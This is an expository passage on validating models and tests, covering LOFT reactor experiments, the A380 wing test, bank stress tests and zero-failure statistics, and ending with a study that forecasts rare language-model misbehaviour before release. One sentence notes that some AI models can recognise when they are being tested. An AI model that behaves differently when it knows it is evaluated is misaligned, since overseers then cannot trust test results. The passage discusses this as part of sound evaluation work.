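|---|---|---|---|
| TRAC-P1A with the Iloeje formula | Los Alamos laboratory | about 5 K lower | 5 s |
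| TRAC-P1A | Los Alamos laboratory | about 50 K higher | 40 s |
| Combustion Engineering's codes | Combustion Engineering | about 95 K higher | 6 s |
| RELAP4/MOD6 | LOFT programme | about 100 K higher | 4.5 s |
| RETRAN | Intermountain Technology | about 120 K higher | 15.5 s |
| WREM | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | about 575 K higher | 36 s |

WREM was the only licensing calculation in this group. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation from the AEC in 1975, ran it with the kind of pessimistic assumptions that companies used for licences. It predicted a peak temperature of about 1,490 K (2,220°F), slightly above the legal limit, while the instruments in the experiment recorded no more than 1,190°F. The licensing rule did not allow companies to count on any rewetting during blowdown, so this was not exactly a failed prediction.

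The best-estimate results can't be judged by peak temperature alone. TRAC-P1A came within 50 K of the measured peak but predicted it 35 seconds late, so it got the course of the accident wrong. On peak temperature alone, it would rank above RELAP4/MOD6, which was 100 K too high but put the peak within half a second of the measured time. Only the version of TRAC with the Iloeje formula, a different rule for when water can wet hot metal again, predicted the early cooling.

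Leach and Linebarger also report the LOFT team's attempts to repair RELAP4/MOD6. Neither starting from the measured conditions of L2-2 nor using a different heat-transfer formula produced the early cooling. The team then cut the calculated flow at the break by about 15 percent and lowered the steam content at which the code switched from its formula for water to its formula for a steam-water mixture. With these changes, the code reproduced the cooling in L2-2. But the repaired version again missed the cooling in L2-3, the same experiment at about one and a half times the power, though it predicted the peak temperature better than before.

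Leach and Linebarger concluded that a commercial reactor would probably rewet early too, and that the licensing rules were more conservative than anyone had thought. The claim about the rules has good support, at least for this kind of break, because WREM's predicted temperatures would still be far too high even if the measurements had a large error. They based the claim about early rewetting on a calculation for Zion, a large commercial plant, which agreed closely with the LOFT measurements. This claim is less secure because the calculation used the repaired RELAP4 model, which had just failed to predict the early cooling in L2-3.

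The early cooling also depended on the pumps, which kept running at nearly normal speed in both experiments. In a later experiment, L2-5, the operators cut power to the pumps at once and disconnected the flywheels that would have kept them turning. The cladding then reached 1,078 K, about 28 seconds after the break. That is still 400 K below the limit, but it suggests the AEC was sensible not to let companies count on early rewetting in every accident.

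### Did the instruments cool the fuel?

The LOFT team measured cladding temperature with thermocouples, electrical thermometers attached to the outside of the fuel rods. Some engineers suspected that the thermocouples had changed the temperature they were measuring. A thermocouple on the surface might act as a cooling fin, delay the moment when the cladding dries out, or catch passing water and help it wet the rod again. It might also cool faster than the metal underneath and so give a false reading.

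Tolman and Coryell (1980), in *Review of LOFT Cladding Temperature Response for L2-2 and L2-3*, compared evidence from separate experiments. In a steady flow of steam, the thermocouples were accurate. Electrically heated rods dried out at the same moment with or without thermocouples, but nuclear rods in another test reactor dried out about a second later with them. In a mixture of steam and water, the thermocouples cooled the whole rod. During reflooding, rods with thermocouples cooled 5 to 10 seconds sooner than rods without them. In some rapid-cooling experiments, the thermocouples may have been measuring the temperature of the water rather than the cladding.

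As an upper bound, Tolman and Coryell estimated that rods without thermocouples in L2-3 may have peaked nearly 100 K higher than the instruments showed, and cooled permanently up to 25 seconds later. Leach and Linebarger had already rejected the idea that the instruments had been wetted while the cladding stayed dry. Among other evidence, a separate sensor above the core had stopped detecting superheated steam at eight seconds, just when the cladding readings fell, as one would expect if the core had cooled. But this does not rule out that the thermocouples had helped to cool the rods they were attached to, so the question was still worth dedicated experiments. Gottula described these experiments, which used nine electrically heated rods, in *Effects of Cladding Surface Thermocouples and Electrical Heater Rod Design* (1984).

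The dispute hardly affects the assessment of the licensing calculation. If the true peak in L2-3 was about 1,014 K, WREM was still some 475 K too high. But the ranking of the other codes changes completely. RELAP4/MOD6 would have been almost exactly right. TRAC-P1A with the Iloeje formula, the most accurate code in the table, would have been about 105 K too low, an error on the dangerous side. If a measurement is wrong, engineers may choose the worse model because it matches. The tests of Hubble's mirror had the same weakness, since they relied on a faulty template.

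### The accident that nobody had concentrated on

While the AEC and its critics argued about the largest possible pipe break, small breaks received much less attention. On 28 March 1979, between the two LOFT experiments, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The valve sat on top of the *pressuriser*, a tank that controls the pressure of the cooling water. The operators saw a high water level in the tank, concluded that the reactor had plenty of water, and cut back the emergency supply. Part of the core melted. Walker calls it the worst accident in the history of US commercial nuclear power, although it did not release large amounts of radiation.

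LOFT's managers brought their small-break experiments forward. In the L3-0 experiment on 31 May, the operators opened the relief valve on LOFT's pressuriser while the core was producing almost no heat. Leach and Linebarger found that the pressuriser filled once water began to boil elsewhere in the system, so a full pressuriser did not prove that the reactor was full of water. They also found that the gauge showed more water than the pressuriser held.

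The team kept the results unprocessed for three weeks so that analysts could finish their calculations without seeing them, apart from some early data they needed to describe the valve. All four codes predicted the pressure well while only steam was escaping, but none was accurate once water began to pass through the valve, because nobody had measured how the valve behaved under those conditions. All four predicted that the water level in the tank would drop at first and then rise quickly, but two, including TRAC-P1A, never showed the tank completely full. Leach and Linebarger concluded that the codes needed more work before they could predict small breaks as well as large ones.

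### When to trust a calculation

The history suggests four conditions for accepting a calculation without a test of the whole system.

The people making the calculation need to understand the physics well enough to know which parts of it are solid. The reactor codes didn't go wrong over the conservation of energy. According to Leach and Linebarger, they went wrong over the flow at the break as it changed from water to a mixture, the movement of density changes through the pipes, and the transfer of heat to water and steam at high pressure. Because engineers could name these weak points, they could design experiments for them. (Developers of AI have no comparable set of equations for how a new model will behave.)

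The model also has to have predicted experiments close to the conditions in which people will rely on it, in whatever respects decide the outcome. A model that fitted one of L2-2 and L2-3 missed the most important event in the other, although the two experiments look very similar. L3-0 took place in the same reactor, but it depended on a valve that had played no part in either. Engineers can't validate a model with data they have used to adjust it, so they need new experiments, preferably with predictions made in advance.

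Engineers should state the uncertainty of both the calculation and the measurements they compare it with. Leach and Linebarger's graphs give the cladding temperatures an uncertainty of 3 K, which can't include an effect of nearly 100 K from attaching the thermometer. In 1988 the NRC began to let companies use best-estimate codes to apply for licences, provided they quantified the uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. This approach resembles the weapons laboratories' method and, unlike a fixed set of pessimistic assumptions, lets a company benefit from better knowledge.

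Where uncertainty remains, a calculation should err on the safe side. The licensing calculation for L2-3 was the least accurate in the table, but it was good enough for setting a legal limit because it was wrong in a known direction. It isn't always obvious which assumption is the pessimistic one. A larger flow through the break empties the reactor sooner, but it also lowers the pressure sooner, and some of the emergency water enters only when the pressure has fallen. Appendix K therefore requires companies to repeat the calculation for a range of break sizes and flow rates. Pessimistic calculations are also a poor guide for operators, who need to know what the gauges will probably show.

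A calculation that meets these conditions can reasonably replace a test of the whole system, but not the smaller experiments that support it. US regulation makes much the same distinction. 10 CFR 50.43(e), a rule the NRC adopted in 2007, covers reactors that differ significantly from the water-cooled designs licensed before 1997, or that use new means of staying safe. The developer must use analysis, appropriate test programmes, experience or a combination of these to demonstrate the performance of each safety feature and to show that the features do not interfere with each other.

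A developer still cannot rely entirely on analysis, because the rule also requires either enough data to assess the analytical tools across normal operation, disturbances and specified accidents, or tests of a prototype plant over the same range. Under an earlier version of this rule, the NRC certified Westinghouse's AP600 in 1999 without a prototype. The design used gravity and natural circulation for emergency cooling. Westinghouse had supported its calculations with experiments on scale models, and the NRC had sponsored its own experiments on a quarter-height model at Oregon State University.

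## What does a stress test show, and what does it miss?

A *stress test* is a trial or simulation under conditions harsher than those people expect in normal use. Engineers run a physical stress test when they bend an aircraft's wings until they break, and regulators run a simulated one when they calculate how much a bank would lose in an imaginary recession. A real wing can break at a point that nobody thought to analyse, but a simulation can only produce failures that its model allows for. Surviving a physical test therefore shows that a wing can bear the stated load, while passing a simulated one shows only that a bank is adequate according to the model.

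### Testing beyond normal use

Suppose dirt has partly blocked the radiator of the hospital's generator. In the monthly run at 150 kilowatts, the radiator still removes heat quickly enough and the gauge reads normal, so staff could repeat that run for years without discovering the blockage. If they run the generator at its full 500 kilowatts on a hot afternoon, it overheats within an hour.

The National Research Council panel recommended harsh tests for weapons early in development, when a fault is cheapest to correct. It pointed to Ford, whose engineers improve reliability mainly by finding and removing the ways a part can fail, instead of just demonstrating that it meets a reliability target. The panel also wanted operational tests at the "edge of the envelope", meaning the most demanding situations in which a system can barely succeed. Analysts can then estimate performance in milder conditions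 by interpolating between tested points, which is generally safer than extrapolating to conditions harsher than any test. Runs at 150 and 500 kilowatts tell the hospital more about a load of 400 than runs at 100 and 150 would. (Adversarial testing of AI models, in which testers search for inputs that make a model misbehave, relies on a similar idea.)

Harsh conditions can also shorten a test. By a common rule of thumb, a material's chemical ageing roughly doubles in speed for every 10°C rise in temperature. Cable insulation kept 40°C hotter than normal would then age 2⁴ = 16 times faster, and engineers could see a year's ageing in about 23 days. But the rule is only approximate, and enough heat will melt the insulation, which would never happen in the hospital. Someone therefore has to judge whether a failure under stress could also occur in use.

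### The A380 wing

European regulators require an airliner's structure to carry its *limit load*, the highest load expected in service, without harmful permanent deformation. It must also carry the *ultimate load*, normally 1.5 times the limit load, for at least three seconds without failing. The extra 50 percent allows for problems such as imperfect materials and errors in the calculated loads. Harris (2019), a test expert at Airbus, quotes both requirements in the presentation *The assessment of Smarter Testing for credibility and maturity*.

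In February 2006, Airbus was bending the wings of an A380 test airframe in Toulouse. The wings had already carried the limit load. AIN's *Airbus thinks it has overcome A380 structural test failure* (2006) reports that the wingtips were more than 24 feet above their normal position when both wings cracked at the same moment, between the engines. The load was 1.45 times the limit load, according to FlightGlobal's *Airbus to reinforce part of A380 wing after March static test rupture* (the headline has the wrong month). The target was 1.5 times the limit load, so the wings broke about 3 percent short of it.

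Airbus had set the loads using finite element analysis, which divides a structure into many small pieces and calculates the forces on each. An error of 3 percent is small for such a complicated structure, but AIN reports that earlier efforts to save weight may have left no margin for error. If the calculated margin at the ultimate load was zero, and the calculation was as likely to overestimate the wing's strength as to underestimate it, the wing had about an even chance of breaking below that load. A heavier wing would probably have passed, but airlines would have paid for more fuel on every flight.

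Airbus decided not to repeat the test. Flight International reported that Noël Forgeard, co-chief executive of Airbus's majority shareholder EADS, told journalists the company had enough evidence to prove the wing was good. The engineers analysed the rupture and designed metal strips to strengthen some of the stringers, the long stiffeners inside the wing. The added weight for wings already built was 30 kilograms, including 14 kilograms of bolts, according to a copy of a Flight International report in the forum thread *A380 modification because of the test results*. Kingsley-Jones reported that Airbus began to install an interim version before the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had approved the modifications, although it had approved the general approach. EASA certified the aircraft in December 2006.

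Airbus calculated, rather than tested, the reinforced wing's ability to carry 1.5 times the limit load. This calculation was much safer than the one made with the repaired reactor codes, which failed to predict the early cooling in LOFT's next experiment, because Airbus extrapolated by only about 3 percent in load from a nearly identical wing and knew exactly where the weak point was. Some risk remained, because a stiffer part can shift load onto its neighbours. Airbus also had a financial interest in avoiding another test, so the regulator's review mattered.

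European guidance allows this mixture. For a new kind of structure, it usually calls for analysis supported by new strength tests up to the ultimate load. A structure similar to an earlier one may need only limited extra tests, and a close derivative may need none. Under the guidance, methods such as finite element analysis are considered reliable for complex structures only when full-scale tests have validated them, and engineers should investigate any disagreement between the tests and the analysis and adjust the analysis. According to Harris, Airbus aims to certify structures mainly through simulation, using physical tests more to validate the simulations than the structures themselves.

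A failed test can be more informative than a pass. In 2010 the wing of the A400M, a military transport, carried 150 percent of its limit load (Airbus Defence & Space, *A400M wing passes critical test*, 2010). The test showed that the wing's breaking point was above 150 percent, but not how far above. When the A380's wing broke in its test, the engineers learned both the breaking load and where their analysis had been slightly too optimistic.

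Neither test could check the limit load itself, which comes from calculations about gusts and manoeuvres. If the true limit load were 10 percent higher than the calculated one, a wing that had carried exactly 1.5 times the calculated load would have carried only 1.36 times the true one (1.5 ÷ 1.1). Engineers also need separate tests for fatigue, the slow growth of cracks over thousands of ordinary flights, because a single large load reveals little about it.

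### How a bank stress test works

Regulators can't create a recession to see whether a bank survives it, so they use a model. They watch the bank's *capital*, which is roughly what would be left for the owners if the bank sold its assets and paid its debts. Losses reduce capital first, and a bank with too little capital may not be able to repay its depositors.

A hypothetical bank has assets of 100, made up of 50 in mortgages, 40 in long-term bonds and 10 in cash. It has capital of 10 and must keep at least 4.5. The regulator assumes a recession in which 20 percent of the mortgages default and the bank recovers half of the money. The bank loses 50 × 0.20 × 0.5 = 5, which leaves capital of 5, so it passes. If the regulator had assumed that 24 percent would default, the same bank would have lost 6, been left with capital of 4, and failed.

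The test's result depends as much on the model as on the scenario. If 20 percent of mortgages default but the bank recovers only 40 percent of the money, the loss is again 6 and the bank fails.

Interest rates can reverse the result. Suppose the bank's bonds lose about 5 percent of their value for every percentage point that interest rates rise, and gain as much when rates fall. A rise of three points costs the bank 40 × 0.15 = 6, so it fails even if no mortgages default. But in a recession where rates fall by two points, the bonds gain 4. If the rules count that gain, even the 24 percent default rate produces a net loss of only 2, and the bank passes.

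(Regulators actually measure capital as a percentage of assets, with safer assets given less weight. The example ignores this to keep the arithmetic short.)

### The exercises of 2009 and 2010

The US test dates from early 2009, during the financial crisis, when investors had lost confidence in the banks because nobody knew how large their losses would be. The Treasury and the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), estimated how much the 19 largest banks would lose in a severe recession. They found that ten of the banks needed a combined $75 billion of extra capital, and published the results. Barr (2023), in *Multiple Scenarios in Stress Testing*, a speech he gave as the Fed's vice chair for supervision, credits the publication with making it easier for banks to raise capital and with restarting lending. This is plausible, but the Treasury had also promised to supply capital to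 banks that couldn't raise it privately, so we can't tell from the recovery how much of the renewed confidence came from the test.

A European stress test had a much worse outcome. In July 2010, the Committee of European Banking Supervisors published results for 91 banks. Only seven failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Both Irish banks tested, Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland, passed. Four months later, Ireland agreed to an international rescue of €85 billion, largely because its banks were in trouble.

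The exercise tested capital but did not simulate depositors and lenders withdrawing their money, as they did from Irish banks that autumn. It also counted losses on government bonds only if banks held them for trading, not if they planned to keep them until repayment. A scenario in which a euro-area government defaulted would have been awkward for governments that were insisting no default could happen. In March 2011 the Irish central bank ran a tougher exercise, with loan losses estimated by an outside firm, and found that four Irish banks needed another €24 billion. Conditions had worsened in the meantime, so the new assumptions do not explain the whole difference, but the July result was clearly a poor guide to whether the two banks were safe.

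### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served mostly technology and life science companies, tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. Most of its deposits exceeded the government's insurance limit. The bank invested the deposits mainly in long-term securities, whose value fell when interest rates rose in 2022. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold $21 billion of these securities at a loss of $1.8 billion. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to request over $100 billion more on 10 March. The two sums together were about 85 percent of the bank's deposits, according to the Federal Reserve's review. Regulators closed the bank that day, 10 March.

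The bank had never taken the Fed's stress test. It had only recently grown large enough to qualify, and after a transition period its first test would have come in 2024. It would have faced the test sooner if Congress and the Fed had not loosened the rules for banks of its size in 2018 and 2019.

An earlier test might not have helped. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* (2023) notes that the Fed's severe scenario for 2022 assumed that interest rates on government bonds would fall and stay very low. Silicon Valley Bank's losses came partly from rising rates, so, like the invented bank, it could have looked healthier in the Fed's hypothetical recession than in the economy of 2022. The older rules on capital and liquidity (the ability to pay out cash on demand) might have helped more, since the Fed estimated in its review that they would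 have exposed a shortage of assets the bank could sell quickly.

From July 2022 the bank repeatedly failed its internal liquidity stress test, which estimates whether a bank could meet large withdrawals. Managers tried to arrange more funding but did not finish, and they also switched to less conservative assumptions in the test. In April, after the bank breached its limit on interest-rate risk, they had similarly changed an assumption about how long depositors would leave their money. Meanwhile, the bank removed some of the contracts that protected it against rising rates. A harsher test would have been of limited use because managers responded to bad results by changing the model.

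### Who sets the scenario, and who knows it in advance?

Silicon Valley Bank's managers designed their own stress tests and had an interest in the results. In the Fed's annual test, by contrast, the regulator writes the scenario and runs its own models, which experts outside the stress-testing programme validate. This prevents a bank from choosing assumptions that suit it, but the regulator can still choose badly. Barr explains that the Fed's policy required the severe scenario to include unemployment of at least 10 percent and a steep fall in house prices. These conditions usually accompany low inflation and falling interest rates, so the policy made the Fed less likely to choose the scenario that would have mattered in 2023. In a speech quoted in Bank Director's *Dispatches From the Last War*, Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, conceded that it was hard to resist the tendency to "fight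 the last war".

Banks can also prepare for a scenario that hardly changes from year to year. Suppose two kinds of loan would each lose 6 percent in a real recession, but the regulator's model predicts 6 percent for one and 4 percent for the other. A bank can improve its result by switching to the second kind without becoming any safer. If many banks do so, they all end up exposed to the same error in the model. (Some AI models can recognise that they are being tested, which creates a related problem.)

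Recent changes in the United States could make the test more predictable. In the 2025 test, the combined capital ratio of 22 large banks fell by 1.8 percentage points, less than in previous years. According to Reg Report (2025), the Fed attributed this partly to "unintended volatility" in its models. In October 2025 the Fed asked for public comment on its models, proposed changes to them and its framework for designing scenarios. It was still reviewing the comments when it published the next results in June 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026).

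The Federal Reserve (2026) reported that large banks would lose more than $708 billion in its hypothetical recession, but that their aggregate capital ratio would fall by only 1.6 percentage points and stay above the required minimum. All 32 banks passed. The Asian Banker attributes the small decline partly to higher interest-rate assumptions, which offset growing losses on loans. The decline varied widely among banks, and reached 3.3 points at the credit card lender Capital One. The results hardly changed anything for the banks. Normally they help determine how much capital each bank must hold above the 4.5 percent minimum, but in February the Fed had voted to keep these extra requirements, which range from 2.5 to 11.5 percent, at their 2025 level until 2027, when it expects to have revised its models.

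There is a good case for publishing the models, because outsiders can look for errors and a bank can plan its lending better if it knows roughly how much capital it will need. The 2025 volatility suggests the models could use more scrutiny. However, publication makes it easier to find loans whose risk a model underestimates.

To make stress tests less predictable, Barr proposes adding exploratory scenarios, which do not affect a bank's required capital. The main test could then stay fairly stable while the exploratory scenarios varied. The Bank of England has run an exploratory exercise every two years since 2017. Varying the scenario can reveal particular weaknesses. For example, the Fed's 2018 test showed that one firm had dangerously concentrated exposures to its trading partners, and the firm promptly reduced the risk.

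A new scenario will still miss a loss that the model leaves out. The Fed's first exploratory market shock had a milder recession and more inflation than the main one, and banks generally did better in it. But the exercise did not cover unrealised losses from interest-rate risk, which had built up at Silicon Valley Bank.

### Failures that happen together

Suppose five copies of the invented bank each lose 5 in the regulator's recession, and all pass. But if they all sell bonds to raise cash, and the sales push bond prices down by 2.5 percent, each bank loses another 40 × 0.025 = 1 on its bonds. That brings each bank's loss to 6, and all five fail. A regulator who examines the banks one at a time would miss this second loss, even with an accurate estimate of the first.

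Barr acknowledges that the Fed's test leaves out much of this kind of contagion. The test is based on past recessions, some of which included contagion, but it may not capture how banks and other financial firms are connected today. Failures can also be correlated within a single bank, as they were at Silicon Valley Bank. Its depositors were technology companies and their investors, who knew each other, read the same news and withdrew their money together. The bank's managers had assumed these deposits were much more stable.

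Regulators can model some of these effects. The Bank of England's tests have included a model of how falling capital at some banks might affect lending between banks. Barr suggests that the Fed could also model how depositors respond to a bank's losses. These models depend on assumptions about how frightened people behave, and there are few past crises to learn from, so their results deserve less confidence than an estimate of ordinary mortgage losses. A rough estimate is still better than leaving contagion out, which amounts to assuming that it is zero.

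### Working backwards from failure

A *reverse stress test* starts with the failure and asks what could cause it. The invented bank can lose 5.5 before it falls below its minimum. Each percentage point of mortgage defaults costs it 0.25, and each point by which interest rates rise costs it 2. With *d* for the percentage of mortgages in default and *r* for the rise in rates, the bank reaches its limit when

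0.25*d* + 2*r* = 5.5

The bank would fail if defaults reached 22 percent or if rates rose by 2.75 points. It would also fail if defaults reached 12 percent and rates rose by 1.25 points together, because the combined loss is the same (3 + 2.5 = 5.5). Neither of these smaller changes looks alarming alone, and a regulator who tested each separately would have passed the bank both times. The next step is to ask which combinations are plausible and what the bank could do about them.

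Withdrawals can also make the bank fail. If rates have risen by three points, its bonds are worth 6 less than it paid, but accounting rules may let it ignore the loss while it holds them. It has only 10 in cash, so if depositors ask for more than that, it has to sell bonds and recognise losses, which may frighten other depositors into leaving. Silicon Valley Bank failed in roughly this way.

The Federal Reserve's review suggested that supervisors use reverse stress tests and "pre-mortem" exercises, in which people imagine that a bank has failed and explain how it happened. Both resemble assumption-based planning and share its weakness, which is that people can work backwards only to causes they can think of. A reverse test also doesn't measure how likely each cause is. Its advantage over an ordinary stress test is that nobody has to guess the right scenario beforehand.

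A bank can also test parts of its emergency plan in practice. For example, it can test its ability to borrow from the Fed's "discount window", which lends to banks that need cash quickly. Silicon Valley Bank did not do this in 2022, and when the run came, it lacked the necessary arrangements and suitable collateral. The Fed's review concluded that better preparation would probably not have saved the bank but could have made its failure more orderly.

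## How many trials are enough?

Airbus broke a single test airframe and learned the strength of the A380's wings to within a few percent, because wings made to the same drawings differ little in strength. A backup generator, however, can start one day and fail the next, so one successful start is weak evidence about the next hundred. When chance affects the result, planners need many trials, and the number depends mainly on how rare a failure they have to rule out.

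### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a system has the same unknown probability *p* of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent, so that one result doesn't change the chances in the next. The system then passes all of *n* trials with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is large, a clean run would take a lot of luck. Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time, and treat anything higher as ruled out:

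(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large *n* the limit is close to 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures that this limit allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 59 | 5% | 50,000 |
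| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

A hospital that starts its generator once a month would need 25 years of clean starts to reach the third row. The limit is the highest failure rate that the results have not ruled out, not an estimate of the actual rate, which may be far below 1 percent for a generator with 300 clean starts. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*, so the hospital would need about 474 trials, not 300, to support the same claim.

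A demanding test also rejects good systems. If the generator's true failure rate is 0.5 percent, half of what the hospital will tolerate, its chance of passing 300 trials without a failure is 0.995^300, or about 22 percent. The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) gives an example of a less strict test, which allows some failures. Suppose the armed forces want 80 percent confidence that a system works at least 81 percent of the time, and can run 50 trials. The system must actually work 88.5 percent of the time to have a 79 percent chance of passing.

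### One failure in a billion hours

Aircraft designers try to keep catastrophic failures of flight-control software to no more than about one in a billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argues that no test can establish such a rate. By the rule of three, the software would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take one computer about 340,000 years, or 10,000 computers about 34 years, with no change to the software.

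Butler and Finelli argued that having separate teams write two programs for the same job does not avoid the need for long testing. If each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But verifying that independence would take as long as the testing it was meant to replace. Programmers often make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so separately written programs can still fail together, much as Ariane 5's two reference units did.

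Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) with a Bayesian argument, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with evidence. If an analyst initially treats every failure rate as equally plausible, and the software runs for *T* hours without failing, its chance of surviving another *t* hours is *T*/(*T* + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, it has an even chance of surviving 1,000 more, but only about a one in a million chance of surviving a billion. A more optimistic prior gives a higher chance of survival, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior and very little from the test.

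Software could still be this reliable, but the two arguments imply that anyone who claims it is must rely mainly on evidence about the design.

### Self-driving cars

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the zero-failure bound to self-driving cars. Crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven, so showing with 95 percent confidence that a self-driving car is no deadlier would take 3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

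This assumes that nobody dies. To estimate the fatality rate to within 20 percent, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injuries are much more common, at about 77 per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough.

Large fleets have since driven far enough to provide good evidence about serious injuries, but much weaker evidence about deaths. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reported 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025. By the company's own comparison, its cars had about 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in those cities. At the average human rate, 127 million miles would produce about 1.4 deaths, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 25 percent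 chance of causing none.

A fleet of 2,500 cars, each covering 150 miles a day, would reach about 275 million miles in two years. So a company can collect the evidence in a reasonable time, but only by putting thousands of cars on public roads first.

### What loosens or tightens the bound

The rule of three assumes that each trial is an independent sample of normal use, and it leaves out everything people knew before the test. Real tests depart from these conditions, so they may need more or fewer trials than the rule gives.

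Earlier evidence can reduce the number of new trials needed. If a hospital has 200 clean starts from an identical generator and adds 100 of its own, it can claim 300. If it thinks the older starts are only half as relevant, it might count them as 100 and claim 200, for a limit of 1.5 percent. *"How Much Testing is Enough?" 25 Years Later* (Wojton, Avery and Simpson, 2019), a review for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, describes how analysts combined data on the US Army's Stryker vehicles, which come in ten versions with many common parts. By using data from all ten versions, and from both developmental and operational tests, they got more precise estimates of reliability than they could from each version alone, including for versions that had not failed at all.

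Combining data from different tests is only safe if the tests used the same definition of a failure. Only one of the three companies competing to build another Army vehicle, the Joint Light Tactical Vehicle, met the desired reliability goal by the operational test. That company had scored its own earlier tests using the operational test's definition of a failure, so it knew which faults to fix first.

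Recording more than pass or fail also helps. The National Research Council's 1998 panel noted that testers generally learn more from recording how far a missile misses its target by than from recording only whether it hits. Similarly, if a generator takes two seconds longer to start each month, that is a warning sign that a record of passes alone would hide.

The bound is too optimistic when trials depend on one another. Suppose a developer tests a chatbot with 300 prompts, made up of ten wordings each of 30 questions, and the chatbot always gets all ten wordings of a question right or all ten wrong. The developer has only 30 independent trials. If the chatbot makes no errors, the upper limit on its error rate at 95 percent confidence is 9.5 percent, not the 1 percent that 300 independent trials would give.

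Changes to the system cause a similar problem. If engineers fix a fault after 250 trials, those trials were done on a system that no longer exists. Counting them assumes that the repair did no harm. That is often reasonable for a new starter battery but harder to defend for software, where a small change can affect distant parts of a program. Retraining an AI model can alter its behaviour almost anywhere. The cautious choice is to restart the count, but a company that updates its product every month may then never finish a long test.

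The bound doesn't hold when an adversary picks the inputs. Seeing no failures in 3 million ordinary requests suggests that fewer than one in a million will fail, but an attacker who finds a request that causes a failure can send it a thousand times a day.

### Where to place the trials

Planners often choose the size of a test through a *power calculation*. They decide on the smallest difference that matters, then work out how many trials would give them a good chance, called the test's *power*, of detecting it. For the Longbow Apache helicopter, planners wanted a 90 percent chance of detecting an improvement in the hit rate from the older Apache's 50 percent to 60 percent, with a 10 percent risk of finding an improvement that didn't exist. According to the National Research Council, this required about 325 firing opportunities for each helicopter.

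The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation (DOT&E) objected to relying on a power calculation for one overall average. DOT&E's *Best Practices for Assessing the Statistical Adequacy of Experimental Designs*, a 2013 memorandum to the military test agencies, argues that an operational test should measure how performance varies across the conditions of use. A power calculation for the average depends only on the number of trials, so the result is the same whether testers fire every shot on a clear day or spread the shots over day, night and smoke.

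How much engineers learn from a set of trials depends on the conditions they choose to test. Suppose they can make 16 runs of the hospital's generator and want to know how hot weather and heavy load affect its coolant temperature. If they made all 16 runs in mild weather at light load, they would get a precise average for those conditions but learn nothing about any others. If they instead made four runs in each combination of mild or hot weather and light or heavy load, they could compare eight hot runs with eight mild ones, and use the same 16 runs to compare eight at heavy load with eight at light load.

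Changing one condition at a time would take 24 runs for the same precision, with eight ordinary, eight hot and eight heavy. It would also never test heat and a heavy load together, the combination that exposes a blocked radiator. Statisticians call the plan with all four combinations a *factorial design*.

DOT&E therefore wants power calculations for the effect of each condition. A test with low power for these effects could miss a real flaw even if it measured the average well. The memorandum allows two exceptions: tests in which testers can't vary the conditions, and tests that must show with confidence that the system exceeds a fixed threshold. It also warns against running only the hardest cases in an operational test. If every severe run of the generator is both hot and heavily loaded, engineers can't tell which condition made it overheat.

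Assumptions can make the estimates from a small test more precise. The National Research Council describes a missile test with four distances, with and without smoke, and one shot in each of the eight combinations. If analysts assume nothing about how the combinations are related, each estimate rests on one shot. If they assume that smoke adds the same amount to the miss at every distance, the variance of each estimate (a measure of its imprecision) falls to 62.5 percent of its original value. If they also assume that the miss grows linearly with distance, the variance falls to 47.5 percent or less of its original value, a reduction that would otherwise require at least twice as many shots. But the estimates will be biased if the assumptions are wrong, and eight shots are too few to check them well.

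Ruling out rare failures in each condition separately takes many trials, whatever the design. If a hospital spreads 300 clean trials evenly over ten equally common conditions, the limit on the overall failure rate is still 1 percent. But each condition gets only 30 trials, so its limit is 9.5 percent.

Testers can also check the results as they arrive and stop once the answer is clear. These *sequential tests* need fewer trials on average for the same confidence and power, provided the planners fix the stopping rule in advance. The 1998 panel thought the armed forces should consider them more often, but acknowledged that it is hard to book soldiers and ranges for a test that may end early. It also wanted planners to weigh the cost of more trials against the consequences of a wrong decision.

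### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, answer billions of queries a day, while a typical evaluation contains hundreds or thousands. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used a much larger sample. They had a new model write the next reply in real conversations from OpenAI's earlier models. Their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 0.003 percent of replies. By the rule of three, ruling out that rate takes about 100,000 replies without the misbehaviour. A behaviour just below the threshold could still occur about 30,000 times in a billion replies.

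Williams and colleagues predicted that one form of misbehaviour would appear in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the rate after release was 35.2. This was their worst error, and a larger sample would not have fixed it. They attribute most of it to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

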